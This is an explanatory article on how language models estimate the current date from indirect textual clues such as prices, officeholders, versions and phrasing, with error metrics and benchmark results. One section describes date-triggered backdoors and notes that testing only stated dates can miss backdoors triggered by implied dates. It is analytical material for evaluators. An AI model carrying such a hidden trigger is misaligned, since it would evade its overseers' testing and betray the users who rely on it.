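# How accurately language models infer the present date from indirect clues in text

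## What it means for a model to infer the date

Date inference means estimating when someone wrote a text, or what today's date is, from evidence other than a stated date. People do this when they date a letter from its mention of a ration book or a new king. Language models do it too, sometimes because a user asks and often in the course of answering something else. For example, a model has to assume a year to answer a question about "the latest iPhone" or "last year's election".

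A language model is a neural network that a developer trains to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across a very large collection of text. The collection contains little or nothing from after a certain date, called the model's *training cutoff*. The network does not change after training ends. Ordinary software can read the computer's clock, but a language model on its own only takes in and produces text. A request sent in June gives the network the same input as the same request sent in December, unless someone has written the date into it.

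The gap between cutoff and use is rarely small. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page, that model has a training cutoff of January 2026. The company released it on June 9, 2026 and will retire it no sooner than June 9, 2027, so its data was more than four months old on the first day and will be more than sixteen months old at the earliest retirement date. Older models stretch further. OpenAI's *GPT-4o* page gives a cutoff of October 1, 2023, and developers can go on calling the model until January 14, 2027, when OpenAI plans to shut it down. That is three years and three months of events missing from the data. Even the newest models lag: Anthropic's *Models overview* shows June 2026 for all four models in the line-up that the company was offering in late 2026. (These are declared cutoffs, the developers' own figures. Tests sometimes put the measured cutoff, where a model's knowledge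 actually falls off, at a different date.)

### Four dates in one conversation

Suppose that in December 2026 someone pastes a July 2019 newspaper article about the fiftieth anniversary of the first Moon landing into a chat with Claude Fable 5 and asks, "How many years ago was this?" Four dates are relevant, and the answer depends on which one the model treats as the present.

| Date | Meaning | In the example | Answer if the model takes it for the present |
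|---|---|---|---|
| Focus time | The period a text is about | July 1969 | 0 years |
| Document date | When someone wrote the text | July 2019 | 50 years |
| Training cutoff | When the model's training data runs out | January 2026 | 56 years |
| Present date | When the model is in use | December 2026 | 57 years |

The answer "50 years" is the tempting mistake, because the article probably contains the phrase "fifty years ago", which was true on the document date. The answer "56 years" is a harder mistake to notice, because it is off by only one year and the model has not misread the article.

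The distinction between focus time and document date comes from research on searching archives. *It's High Time* (Piryani, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025), a survey of question answering about time, gives the example of an article on the 2010 Academy Awards that was published in 2013. Its focus time is 2010 and its document date is 2013. Researchers treat estimating each as a separate task. Document dating takes the full text and returns a single timestamp, typically a year or a month. Focus time estimation returns one or more intervals, because a text can discuss several periods. The two tasks also rely on different words. In the Moon article, "Apollo" and "Saturn V" point to a focus time of 1969, while a passing mention of a streaming documentary points to a document date in the 2010s. A model that gives all the words equal weight will estimate a date between the two, which is wrong for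 both tasks.

Focus time can also be later than the document date, as in a budget forecast or a novel set in 2040. A model that mistakes focus time for the document date will place the present too late when reading these texts and too early when reading a history article.

Wallat, Jatowt and Anand (2024), in *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models*, apply the same pair of terms to questions as well as documents. A question typed today has today as its creation time, their name for the document date. Inferring the present therefore amounts to dating the newest text in the input, which is usually the user's message. That message may be very short, and the text above it, though longer and with more clues, is old. For example, someone could have typed "How many years ago was this?" in any year since chat interfaces were invented.

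Old text still gives a lower bound on the present date, because nobody can paste an article before it is published. The 2019 article shows that the date is 2019 or later. The training cutoff raises that bound to January 2026, if the model's estimate of its own cutoff is right, but neither clue gives an upper bound.

### Stated and implied dates

The simplest remedy is to supply the date. A *stated date* is one that someone gives the model, most often in the system prompt, the block of instructions that an operator places before the conversation. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains a slot that the company's software fills with the current date and time. It also instructs the model to answer as "a highly informed individual in Jun 2026 would" when talking to someone from that date. Given a stated date, the model can answer the Moon question by subtraction.

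Many requests carry no such line. Anthropic's *System prompts* page covers the company's own web, desktop and mobile apps, and Anthropic notes there that the updates it publishes do not apply to its API, which other companies' programs use to call the model. Developers who want the model to have the date must add it themselves. OpenAI recommends web search to API users as a way to bridge the gap between a model's cutoff and current events, but developers have to turn that on too. If a program does neither, the model has only the clues in the text to infer the date from.

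An *implied date* is one that a reader can only infer from other content. Piryani and colleagues list several kinds of clue that need interpretation: relative expressions such as "last week", vague ones such as "recently", and phrases like "Clinton's presidency" that identify a period without containing a date. Prices, technologies, officeholders and turns of phrase offer similar clues, and several weak clues together can narrow the range of possible dates considerably.

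A text can state one date and still only imply the present date. The Moon article has "July 2019" printed at the top, which is the date of the document, so the present is still implied. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), in the version of November 9, 2026, both states the present date and implies it. Claude Opus 5 has a reliable knowledge cutoff at the end of May 2026, but the prompt includes a notice that Anthropic suspended access to two other models in June and restored it on July 1, 2026. If the line with the current date were deleted, the notice would still imply a present of July 2026 or later. Anyone who wants to hide the date from a model therefore has to look for such clues as well as the date line.

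### Why the present is the hardest date

When a model dates a text from 2009, its training data contains plenty of other text from that year, and plenty of later text recording what happened in it. The present usually falls after the training cutoff, so the model has to extrapolate the current date without samples of how people write now or records of who holds office and what things cost.

To extrapolate, the model has to estimate when its training data ends and how much time has passed since. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) offers fairly encouraging evidence on the first estimate. It tested 13 base models, which have been through the main stage of training on general text but no later fine-tuning. Each model was given the words "In [year] there" to find the first year at which present and future verbs ("is", "are",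 "will") became more likely than past ones ("was", "were"). That year was, on average, about ten months from the training cutoff. A model's choice of verb tense therefore clearly reflects its cutoff, even when it hasn't been asked about dates.

A model cannot learn from its training data how much time has passed since its cutoff. Text from before January 2026 does not record that Claude Fable 5 came out in June or when a particular user would open a chat with it. The right number of months to add to the cutoff ranges from about four to more than sixteen, depending on when the request arrives. A model could estimate this number from how long earlier models took to reach the public and how long they stayed in service. If it therefore guessed December 2026 whenever it had no better clue, it would be wrong by at most about six months for requests between June 2026 and June 2027.

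If a model treats its training cutoff as the present date, its error grows by a month every month. For GPT-4o, that error would have been ten months for the version dated August 6, 2024, and would be more than thirty-nine months at the shutdown in January 2027, even though the model would be no worse at reading clues.

### How to measure the errors

For example, van Adrichem and colleagues tested 13 models. The true date here is each model's training cutoff, and the estimate is the year at which its verb tense switches. In whole years, four estimates had no error, six were one year early, two were two years early, and one was one year late.

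*Exact-year accuracy*, the share of estimates that give the right year, is 31% (4 of 13). A miss of one year counts the same as a miss of thirty, so this measure doesn't show how far off the wrong estimates are.

*Mean absolute error* is the average size of the misses regardless of direction, or the average of |ŷ − y|, where ŷ is the estimate and y is the true date. Here the misses add up to 11 years across 13 models, which gives 0.85 years, or about ten months. A single bad estimate can dominate this figure. When the researchers repeated the test with months as well as years, the mean absolute error was about nine months, but OLMo2-7B's miss of 61 months made up over half of the total. Without that model, the average drops below five months.

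*Bias* is the average of ŷ − y with the sign kept, so early and late errors cancel. The 13 errors sum to −9 years, which gives a bias of −0.69 years, so the estimates are about eight months early on average. *Spread* is how far the individual errors scatter around that average. It is usually given as a standard deviation, which here is 0.82 years, or about ten months. Separating the two is useful because anyone who knows the bias can correct for it. Adding one year to all 13 estimates raises the number of exact hits from four to six and lowers the mean absolute error to 0.62 years, but no constant shift changes the spread.

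These errors are all measured against the cutoff. The same estimates are much further off when measured against the present. Llama 3.1-8B, which has a cutoff of December 2023, switched tense at 2022, which is one year early by its cutoff and four years early for a person running it in 2026. An error figure for date inference means little without knowing which of the four dates it is measured against.

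Some studies ask for a category instead of a year, such as whether a text comes from before or after the cutoff. Accuracy is misleading when one category is much larger than the other. If 90 of 100 texts come from before the cutoff, a model that labels every text "before" is 90% accurate but identifies none of the 10 later texts. *Macro-F1* gives small categories as much weight as large ones by averaging the F1 scores of all the labels. A label's F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of texts given the label that are correctly labeled, and recall is the share of texts that should have the label that were given it. In this example, F1 is 0.95 for "before" and 0 for "after", so macro-F1 is 0.47.

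The *false-positive rate* and *false-negative rate* separate the two kinds of mistake. Let "after the cutoff" be the positive label, and suppose a better model wrongly labels 9 of the 90 earlier texts "after" and misses 2 of the 10 later ones. Its false-positive rate is 9/90, or 10%, and its false-negative rate is 2/10, or 20%. But 9 of the 17 texts it labels "after" are actually earlier texts. When positive cases are rare, most positive labels can be wrong even if the false-positive rate is modest.

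### Backdoors and triggers

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only under a particular condition, called the *trigger*. The trigger might be a rare phrase or a date. For example, a model with a date trigger might behave normally through 2026 and differently from 2027 on. When the trigger is absent, the model looks like any other, so ordinary testing is unlikely to expose the behaviour. Van Adrichem and colleagues mention backdoors among the harms that a flawed notion of the current time can make possible, since an adversary could set one off by manipulating the year.

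A model can simply read a stated date, but when the trigger is an implied date, activation depends on the model's own estimate, and any error in that estimate can shift when the backdoor activates. Suppose the condition is "2027 or later" and a model's estimates run eight months early on average. The typical request would then not activate the backdoor until about September 2027. If the estimates also vary by ten months either way, some requests would activate it in late 2026, and others would fail to do so well into 2028. Activations before the condition holds are false positives, called *false activations* here. A model that assumes the present date is its training cutoff would never activate the backdoor on text without clues, however many years it stayed in use.

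An evaluator who changes only the date in the system prompt is testing only for backdoors triggered by stated dates. A backdoor triggered by prices, product names or news in the user's documents could stay inactive during the test.

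## How prices, technologies, officeholders and phrasing reveal a date

A detail helps date a text if people wrote it more often in some years than in others. "Selfie" is a strong clue because hardly anyone used the word before about 2010, while "the" is almost useless because English writers have used it at a similar rate for centuries. Some clues give only an earliest date, and others give an interval of anywhere from a few weeks to a century.

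### Events, products and technologies

Mentioning an event or a product release normally sets an earliest date for a text, but not a latest one. Nobody could report Iraq's invasion of Kuwait before August 1990, but people still write about it. Popescu and Strapparava (2015), in *SemEval 2015, Task 7*, described a competition to date snippets of newspaper text from 1700 to 2010, and warned that a program has to check whether a snippet treats an event as past. One of their example snippets describes American troops leaving for Saudi Arabia "today", which dates the snippet to 1990.

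Verb forms can date a text precisely relative to a known event. On the morning of July 20, 2026, ABC News' *Andy Burnham to become UK's next prime minister* (2026) described the change of leader as still to come. About three hours later, CNA's *Andy Burnham becomes UK prime minister after meeting king* (2026) reported it in the present tense.

A text can mention an event before it happens or a product before it goes on sale. Another competition snippet forecasts how much of a utility's electricity will be nuclear "by 1971", so its author was writing before 1971. The safe lower bound on a text's date is therefore when news of the event or product first became public.

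Technologies date a text only loosely, because they take years to spread and years to disappear. A merchant who has "cabled the English house" could be writing at almost any time in the century or so when firms relied on telegraph cables. The competition organisers date that snippet to about 1900, but it also contains the spelling "to-morrow", which helps narrow the date.

### Officeholders

An officeholder's name dates a text to that person's term. A news report that describes Keir Starmer acting as prime minister dates from between July 5, 2024 and July 20, 2026. The length of the interval varies by job and person, from Liz Truss's seven weeks as prime minister to Elizabeth II's seventy years as queen. Britain has changed prime ministers so often since 2016 that the name of the current one narrows a text's date to about three years or less.

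A title without a name can fit several periods. "Her Majesty" could mean Anne, Victoria or Elizabeth II, among others. In one of Popescu and Strapparava's snippets, Her Majesty promises a pardon after someone "brokt" into a house, and the spelling narrows this to Anne's reign, around 1705. Americans also keep using a president's title after he leaves office, so "President Obama" dates a text to 2009–2017 only if the text shows him doing the job.

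### Prices

The competition's example of a price clue is an advertisement for red blankets at $1.98 a pair. The organisers could say only that a dollar bought far more then than it does now, and that the advertisement can't be too far from modern times.

How much a price narrows the date depends on how fast prices were rising and how much they varied between sellers. If sellers' prices for the same item differ by a fraction *v* and annual inflation is *i*, the price leaves an uncertainty of roughly

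ln(1 + *v*) / ln(1 + *i*) years

in either direction. With a 20% difference between sellers, that is about six years at 3% inflation, two years at 10%, and five months at 50%. A price is therefore a poor clue in a stable economy and a good one during very high inflation. The formula also assumes that the reader knows the place and the quality of the goods. A small-town rent from 2026 may match a London rent from decades earlier. The currency can be more useful than the amount: a Croatian menu priced only in kuna comes from between 1994, when the country introduced the kuna, and the end of 2022, when it switched to the euro.

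### Spelling, vocabulary and style

Phrasing changes slowly, and people keep the habits of their youth, so phrasing usually dates a text only to within decades. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares two explanations of blood flow. An 1888 medical textbook reads "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke", while a current language model used the phrase "the primary driver of blood flow". Every word in the newer sentence existed in 1888, but "primary driver" is rare before 1960.

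To measure such differences, they trained a classifier on 66,000 passages published between 1700 and the 2020s. It assigns a probability to each ten-year period, and they scored it in years with a measure that penalises both wrong dates and unnecessarily wide ranges. On passages from 1831 to 1930 by authors not in its training data, the average error was 16.7 years.

*Decoding the Past* (Pinto, Pinho and Pratas, 2025) dated English texts spanning five centuries with a statistical model simpler than a language model. The model used five groups of features: how well the text compresses, its lexical structure, its readability, its new words, and distances involving function words (small grammatical words such as "of" and "which"). Using all five groups, it named the right century 76.7% of the time and the right decade 26.1% of the time, against 20% and 2.3% for random guessing. Its decade estimates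 were off by 30 years on average. The function-word distances and lexical structure contributed most, so the most useful evidence was spread across the whole text rather than concentrated in a few quaint words. But accuracy fell by 26.4 percentage points on books from another digital library, which suggests the model had partly learned the peculiarities of one collection.

Ordinary phrasing gives a model almost no help in telling 2025 from 2026. A newly coined word or piece of slang is more useful because, like a mention of a product release, it sets an earliest possible date for the text.

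### Versions, web addresses and identifiers

Technical text often contains much better clues. A program that calls the GPT-4o version dated August 6, 2024 was written in or after that month. A list of the software packages a project depends on can narrow the date further. If it names fifty packages and each gets an update every month or two, the newest version in the list probably came out within weeks of the last time someone updated the project. The newest version gives the best estimate because old versions stay in use for years.

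Some identifiers contain a date outright. Many news sites put the publication date in an article's web address. The preprint server arXiv numbers papers by year and month, so the number of Underwood and colleagues' paper begins with 2609, for September 2026. A text that cites the paper by number must be at least that recent, even if no date appears anywhere else in it. (System prompts and tool descriptions are full of such clues.)

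### Combining clues with Bayes' rule

Most texts contain several clues, and Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine them:

P(year | clues) ∝ P(clues | year) × P(year)

P(year) is the *prior*, the probability of each year before looking at the clues. P(clues | year) is the *likelihood*, the probability of finding those clues in a text from that year. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Multiplying the prior by the likelihood for every year, then dividing each product by the sum of all the products, gives probabilities that add up to 100%.

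Suppose that a text could come from any year from 2023 to 2026, with equal probability. It mentions a software version released at the start of 2025 and quotes a price that has become more common each year. The numbers are invented:

| Year | Prior | Likelihood of the version | Likelihood of the price | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0% |
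| 2025 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0375 | 43% |
| 2026 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 57% |

The version rules out 2023 and 2024 but fits 2025 and 2026 equally well. The price alone would leave a 10% chance of 2023 and a 20% chance of 2024, but it is the only clue that favours 2026 over 2025.

The prior matters as much as the clues. If a model's prior makes 2025 twice as probable as 2026, the same evidence gives 60% for 2025. Zeros are also dangerous, because no amount of other evidence can correct them. The zero for 2024 is wrong if a test release of the software was available late that year, so a small number such as 0.01 is safer.

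Multiplying the likelihoods of separate clues is correct only if the clues are independent, meaning that once the year is fixed, one clue doesn't make another more or less likely. Many clues aren't independent. Suppose the text is a restaurant menu with ten prices, and the owner always raises them all together. The other nine prices then add no information to the first, so the probability of 2026 should stay at 57%. Someone who multiplies all ten likelihoods will favour 2026 by (0.4/0.3)¹⁰, or about 18 to 1, and report 95%, which is the right favoured year but far too much confidence. The same error occurs when three documents in a conversation all copy one out-of-date press release and are counted as separate evidence.

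### Estimating the likelihoods by counting words

In the example, the likelihoods were made up. The early statistical method got them by counting. Piryani and colleagues trace it to work in 2005 by de Jong and colleagues, who compared the vocabulary of an undated document with the vocabulary of each period. Kumar, Lease and colleagues (2012), in *Dating Texts without Explicit Temporal Cues*, applied the idea to Wikipedia biographies of people who lived between 3800 BC and AD 2010. They first deleted all dates and numbers. Then they cut the timeline into ten-year periods and, for each one, pooled the biographies of everyone alive in it and calculated how frequent each word was. For a new text they multiplied the frequencies of all its words:

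P(text | period) = P(word₁ | period) × P(word₂ | period) × …

The prior was each period's share of the training biographies. To avoid zero probabilities for words missing from a period, the method mixed in a little of each word's frequency in the whole collection. The estimated date was the midpoint of the most probable period.

The median error was 22 years and the mean was 36 (22.5 and 37.4 on the final test set). The mean was higher because some errors were very large. Always guessing 1915 would have given a median error of 38.5 years and a mean of 81. Rare surnames such as "Capote" and words such as "wavelength" were among the most useful for estimating dates, while "goodness" and "lantern" were among the least useful.

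The target was the middle of the person's life, which is a focus time. Wikipedia's volunteers wrote all of the biographies in the 2000s, so the document dates hardly differed. To test document dates as well, Kumar and colleagues used the same word counts to estimate when 345 short stories were published, with a median error of 19 years. Fiction contains few historical names, so much of the evidence for the dates must have come from ordinary vocabulary.

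The method treats every word as independent, which can lead to large errors. It placed short lists of events from around AD 150–250 in the second century BC, nearly four hundred years too early. The lists contained words such as "Roman", "Greek", "Han" and "Dynasty", which make up a larger share of the training text for the earlier period. These words tend to appear together, so multiplying their frequencies counts one topic several times.

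### Training on text with dates attached

A language model can learn subtler links between wording and time than a table of word counts can. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021), Dhingra, Cole and colleagues continued training T5, a Google language model, on a million news articles from each year from 2010 to 2018. They extracted the dates from the articles' web addresses or page code. The model had to fill in names and dates hidden in sentences. They trained one version with the year at the start of each example, in the form "year: 2014", and another on the same articles without the year.

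The prefix lets the model keep facts from different years apart. "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___" should end in Real Madrid for 2012 and Juventus for 2019. Without a year, a model tends to blend the answers or give the one more prominent in its training data. Adding dates slightly improved scores on a test of such changeable facts. For the training years, the model with dates got an F1 score (here, the word overlap between its answer and the correct one) of 29.6 out of 100, and the model without them got 28.1. For 2019 and 2020, which neither model had trained on, the scores were 22.2 with dates and 19.8 without.

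A model trained this way estimates P(words | year), the likelihood in Bayes' rule. Someone could date a sentence by running it through the model once with each year as the prefix and picking the year that makes the words most probable. The fill-in tests only had models predict words from a given year, so their scores don't measure how well this would work. Piryani and colleagues conclude that most models trained with time signals still have trouble with vague or implicit clues.

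Models can learn which wording belongs to which date without training on texts that have dates attached, because ordinary web text already has many dates close to the wording they belong to. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) looked for this knowledge in embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents a text. They subtracted the embeddings of some texts at one end of a period from those of texts at the other end to get a direction for time, then ranked the remaining texts along it. For US State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, this recovered the order fairly accurately, although nobody had trained the embedding models to date texts. However, each speech is mostly about the year of its delivery, so the test can't separate document date from focus time, the period a text is about.

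### Clues from after the cutoff

All of these methods learn likelihoods from text of known periods, so they date clues from before the training cutoff much better than clues from after it. The training data of a model with a January 2026 cutoff includes thousands of texts that name Keir Starmer as prime minister, so the model can date such a text to within about two years. The same data includes texts that name Andy Burnham as mayor of Greater Manchester. The phrase "Prime Minister Andy Burnham" has a likelihood close to zero in every year the data covers, so it could be a mistake, fiction, or news from after the cutoff.

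Whether a model should believe a text that names Burnham as prime minister depends heavily on how likely it already thought a change of prime minister was. Suppose that one in twenty texts written after a change the model hasn't seen would name Burnham, and that one in a thousand written before any change would do so through error or invention. A model that starts with a 2% probability that such a change has happened ends up at about even odds that the text is genuine, while one that starts at 50% ends up 98% sure. A model that takes its training cutoff for the present date is close to the first case, so it may dismiss the best evidence that its assumed date is wrong.

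Dhingra and colleagues' study shows a related imbalance in T5 models that were each trained on a single year of news. Their scores dropped on text from other years, and dropped further for later years than for earlier ones. A year's news often repeats facts from earlier years but cannot include facts that emerged later.

Some clues follow a rule, so a model can use them to infer dates after its training cutoff. CNA gave Burnham's age as 56. Burnham was born in January 1970, so the article must date from between January 2026 and January 2027, and a model trained in 2023 could work that out by addition. The same arithmetic dates an advertisement for a one-year-old 1935 Ford, another of the competition snippets, to about 1936. It also works for anniversaries. Version numbers that count upwards are less exact, but a model that has seen version 5 of a program can infer that version 8 is later.

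The absence of newer clues is weak evidence that a text is old. Suppose one in twenty texts written since July 2026 mentions the prime minister, Burnham. The probability that a text doesn't mention him is then 0.95 if it was written after July and 1 if it was written before. If the two periods were equally likely to begin with, the missing name lowers the probability of "after July" only from 50% to 49%. Absence is strong evidence only where the newer item would almost certainly appear, as in a full list of British prime ministers that ends with Starmer. Even then, a model trained on data up to January 2026 cannot detect the missing name, because its data includes no prime minister after Starmer.

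All of these effects tend to make a model date new text too early if it relies on the clues it can date and discounts the ones it can't.

### Separate tests of each clue

Phrasing has the best evidence separate from other clues, from the studies of historical prose above. For named events and people, the main comparison is still the 2015 competition. Popescu and Strapparava put snippets with famous names or events in one subtask and snippets with only surface clues, such as spelling, prices and register, in another. They expected names to allow more precise dating, so they asked for intervals of 2, 6 and 12 years in the first subtask and 6, 12 and 20 years in the second.

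The results did not support this. Both subtasks used 12-year intervals, and two programs entered both. One chose the right interval for 7.4% of the snippets with names and 14.3% of those without, while the other scored 9.0% and 6.7%. The comparison is biased against names, because the organisers supplied only 167 training snippets with them and 5,436 without. A third program put 91% of the snippets with names in the right two-year interval, but only by finding the original pages on the web and copying their dates.

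Those programs predate current language models, and newer tests, such as *Temporal Text Classification with Large Language Models* (Raihan and Zampieri, 2026), give only one overall score for each collection of texts. None of these studies tests officeholders, prices, software versions, web addresses or identifiers separately. The precision given here for those clues comes from calendars and arithmetic, and a language model may be much less precise.

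A good test would change one clue at a time and leave the rest of the text alone. It would also need a better baseline than chance. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, used ChronoGPT, a family of small models, each trained only on text from before a fixed date. They gave the model with a 2011 cutoff the dates of quarters from 2012 to 2024 and asked whether US economic growth had been above or below 2%. All of its training text predated those quarters, yet it ranked a strong quarter above a weak one 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Arunkumar and colleagues attribute such scores to the models' existing associations with dates and eras. A model could likewise guess the right year for a text without using the clue. Comparing it with a model trained before the clue existed would help to detect this.

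## How well models date documents and events

The best chat models of 2024 usually identified the period of an old text from about 75 words, as long as each period lasted 70 years or more. In another test, which used news headlines from 2018 to 2024, the best open model identified the right year 55% of the time and the right month 23% of the time. Scores depend on how much text the model gets and how many dates it has to choose from, so the same model can score well on one test and poorly on another.

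### Choosing between long periods

Raihan and Zampieri gave seven language models passages of old text and asked them to pick each passage's most likely period from a list. The passages came from three collections. Colonia contains Portuguese texts from the sixteenth to the early twentieth century, divided by century. The Corpus of Late Modern English Texts (CLMET) contains British English from 1710 to 1920, divided into three 70-year periods. The third collection is the set of newspaper snippets from the 2015 competition, which they trace to the archive of *The Spectator*, a British weekly.

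Raihan and Zampieri cut the passages to 10, 50 or 100 *tokens*, the words and word fragments a language model processes. (A hundred tokens is about 75 English words.) A *zero-shot* prompt contained only instructions and the passage, while a *five-shot* prompt added five sample passages with their correct periods. Three of the models were commercial. The other four were small open models, which anyone can download, with 4 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The baseline was a support vector machine, a standard statistical classifier, which learned from the word frequencies in each collection.

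The scores below are macro-F1, where 1 is perfect. Each pair lists the zero-shot score first and the five-shot score second.

| Collection | Tokens | Word frequencies | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Best small open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonia | 10 | 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.61 | 0.35 / 0.45 | 0.39 / 0.50 | 0.18 / 0.25 |
| Colonia | 50 | 0.65 | 0.68 / 0.72 | 0.72 / 0.88 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.28 / 0.38 |
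| Colonia | 100 | 0.69 | 0.71 / 0.96 | 0.68 / 0.91 | 0.77 / 0.82 | 0.36 / 0.51 |
| CLMET | 10 | 0.70 | 0.52 / 0.48 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.41 / 0.40 | 0.18 / 0.26 |
| CLMET | 50 | 0.77 | 0.73 / 0.85 | 0.60 / 0.62 | 0.63 / 0.67 | 0.27 / 0.39 |
| CLMET | 100 | 0.78 | 0.78 / 0.87 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.72 / 0.78 | 0.35 / 0.53 |
| Spectator | 10 | 0.71 | 0.46 / 0.52 | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.43 / 0.45 | 0.16 / 0.26 |
| Spectator | 50 | 0.72 | 0.71 / 0.78 | 0.62 / 0.85 | 0.57 / 0.73 | 0.24 / 0.39 |
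| Spectator | 100 | 0.72 | 0.80 / 0.91 | 0.76 / 0.74 | 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.32 / 0.52 |

Language models do much better on longer passages. On the Spectator texts, GPT-4o's zero-shot score rises from 0.46 with 10 tokens to 0.80 with 100, and five examples raise it to 0.91. The word-frequency classifier improves only from 0.71 to 0.72. With 10 tokens it beats every language model on both English collections, probably because it learned the topics and names typical of each period in the collection from a whole training set, while a language model given five examples has much less information to use.

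The question "How many years ago was this?" is about eight tokens long, and even 100 tokens may be too few for the best results. Feuerstein and colleagues cite earlier work in which similar models dated texts best when given 800 tokens or more.

Without further training, the four small open models gave answers on CLMET that contained almost no information about the date. Random guessing would score about 0.33, and always naming the same period would score about 0.17 if the three periods were equally common. The models scored between 0.14 and 0.18 on ten-token passages and between 0.28 and 0.35 on the longest ones. Fine-tuning (further training on labelled passages from each collection) raised their scores on 100-token passages to between 0.61 and 0.78, roughly level with the word-frequency classifier's 0.69 to 0.78.

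Differences of a few points between models probably mean little. Claude's five-shot score on the Spectator texts drops from 0.85 on 50-token passages to 0.74 on 100-token passages, even though the longer passages contain everything in the shorter ones.

The wide periods also make the results look better than they are. Claude's 0.93 on CLMET means it nearly always picked the right one of three periods, but it could still have been decades off. An answer of 1780–1850 is correct for a novel from 1785 even if the model would have guessed 1845. For the Spectator texts, the overview in Raihan and Zampieri's paper gives about four periods, roughly one per century, but the sample prompt lists sixteen periods of 20 years. GPT-4o's 0.91 would be far more impressive with sixteen options than with four.

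A model may also have seen the test passages in training, as Raihan and Zampieri acknowledge. Their sample passage for CLMET is the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*. A model that recognises it can recall that the novel came out in 1813 without judging the style. Obscure books reduce this problem. When Underwood and colleagues hid names in passages from 16 little-known books and asked four models, including GPT-5.4, to fill them in, the models got none right in 240 tries. A dating test built from such passages would better measure how well models infer dates from the text itself.

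Raihan and Zampieri also had the three commercial models write imitations of texts from each period, then tested the open models on them. An answer counted as correct if it named the period being imitated, although every imitation was written in the 2020s. After fine-tuning, Google's Gemma 2 scored 0.84 on the imitation Spectator snippets and 0.78 on the real ones. The fine-tuned models had learned to date texts by their style, which is easy to imitate.

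### Decades and single years

Underwood and colleagues built their classifier by further training DeBERTa, a small language model from Microsoft, to give a probability for each decade. During training, they spread the correct answer for each passage over the neighbouring decades in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 years, so that smaller errors received smaller penalties.

The error of 16.7 years that they report for passages from 1831 to 1930 is not an average miss. It is a *continuous ranked probability score*, which judges a whole forecast instead of a single guess:

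CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the true year, X and X′ are two years drawn at random from the forecast, and E means the average over many draws. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the true year. The second term reduces the penalty for a spread-out forecast, so a classifier scores better by spreading probability over several years than by putting it all on one wrong year. If the forecast names a single year, the second term is zero and the score is the error in years.

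A forecast that spread its probability evenly over 1700 to 2029, the range of the training passages, would score about 31 years on these texts. Spreading it evenly over 1831 to 1930 would score 16.7, the same as the classifier. On average, then, the classifier's forecast is about as informative as knowing which hundred years the passage comes from. The passages were short, some of them a single sentence, and Underwood and colleagues note that longer ones allow more precise dating.

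Small errors are much easier to achieve when the possible dates span fewer years. *TempRetriever* (Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues, 2025) describes a search system for old news that matches the date of a question to the dates of articles. For questions without a date, the system uses a predictor based on BERT, a small language model from Google, trained on 17,919 short descriptions of events from 1987 to 2007, each labelled with its year. On 2,240 other descriptions, the predictor's mean absolute error was 3.51 years, and it named the exact year 20% of the time.

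That error looks small next to those for nineteenth-century prose partly because the predictor had only 21 years to choose from. If the events were spread evenly, answering 1997 every time would miss by 5.2 years on average and be exactly right 5% of the time. The predictor's average error is about a third smaller than that. For the Greek papyri in *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026), always answering with the median date misses by 184 years. An average error is hard to interpret without the error of a constant guess for comparison.

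The predicted years were too rough to improve search. On questions with a stated date, using dates raised the share of top search results containing the answer from 63% to 70%. On questions where the system had to predict the date, the version that did best in validation scored 41.7% on the test questions, compared with 41.9% for a search that ignored dates.

### Months and days

*Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (Herel, Bartek and colleagues, 2024) dated news events by putting each candidate date before a headline and choosing the date that gave the date and headline together the highest probability. This score combined the model's prior for each date with the likelihood of the headline given that date.

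Their test covered more than 8,000 events from 2018 to 2024, each described in a headline of at most 30 words. The model first chose a year. If the year was right, it chose a month in that year, and if the month was also right, it chose a day. They ran the test on open models from 2024 with 1 to 72 billion parameters.

Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters did best, choosing the right year for 55% of the events. When the year was right, it chose the right month 42% of the time, so it got both right for 23% of all events. It found the exact day for 2%. The weakest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, chose the right year for 22%, compared with 14% for random guessing.

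The chat version of the same Gemma model, further trained to follow instructions, found the right year for only 44% of the headlines. Herel and colleagues suspect that this training weakens a model's memory for specific facts. The method may also understate what chat models can do, because they must choose without first reasoning about the headline. Results also depend on how the researchers write the date. In trials with small models, accuracy for years ranged from 27% to 32% across date formats.

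In *Time-R1*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) let models reason before answering. They used headlines and summaries from more than 200,000 *New York Times* articles published between January 2016 and December 2023, and asked for the month of each event. They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, to do this better through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes high-reward ones more likely.

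The main part of the reward for the month task was

accuracy = e^(−α × months off)

At α = 0.1, an exact answer scores 1, an answer one month off scores 0.90, six months off scores 0.55, and a year off scores 0.30. The model wrote five answers to each question, and training favoured those that scored above the average of the five. If only the exact month had been rewarded, the model would have learned nothing from a question when all five answers missed. With the graded reward, an answer four months off still scores higher than one two years off.

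Training began with the headlines that the original model could already date to within three months. Liu and colleagues then added the harder ones, lowering α to 0.07 so that an answer a year off scored 0.43, and gradually raised α back to 0.1. They also added three related tasks: estimating the gap between two events, putting three events in order, and filling in a hidden month or year. Each task required the model to date the events first. The reward also included small bonuses, worth up to 0.1, for the correct format and penalties for rambling or refusing to answer.

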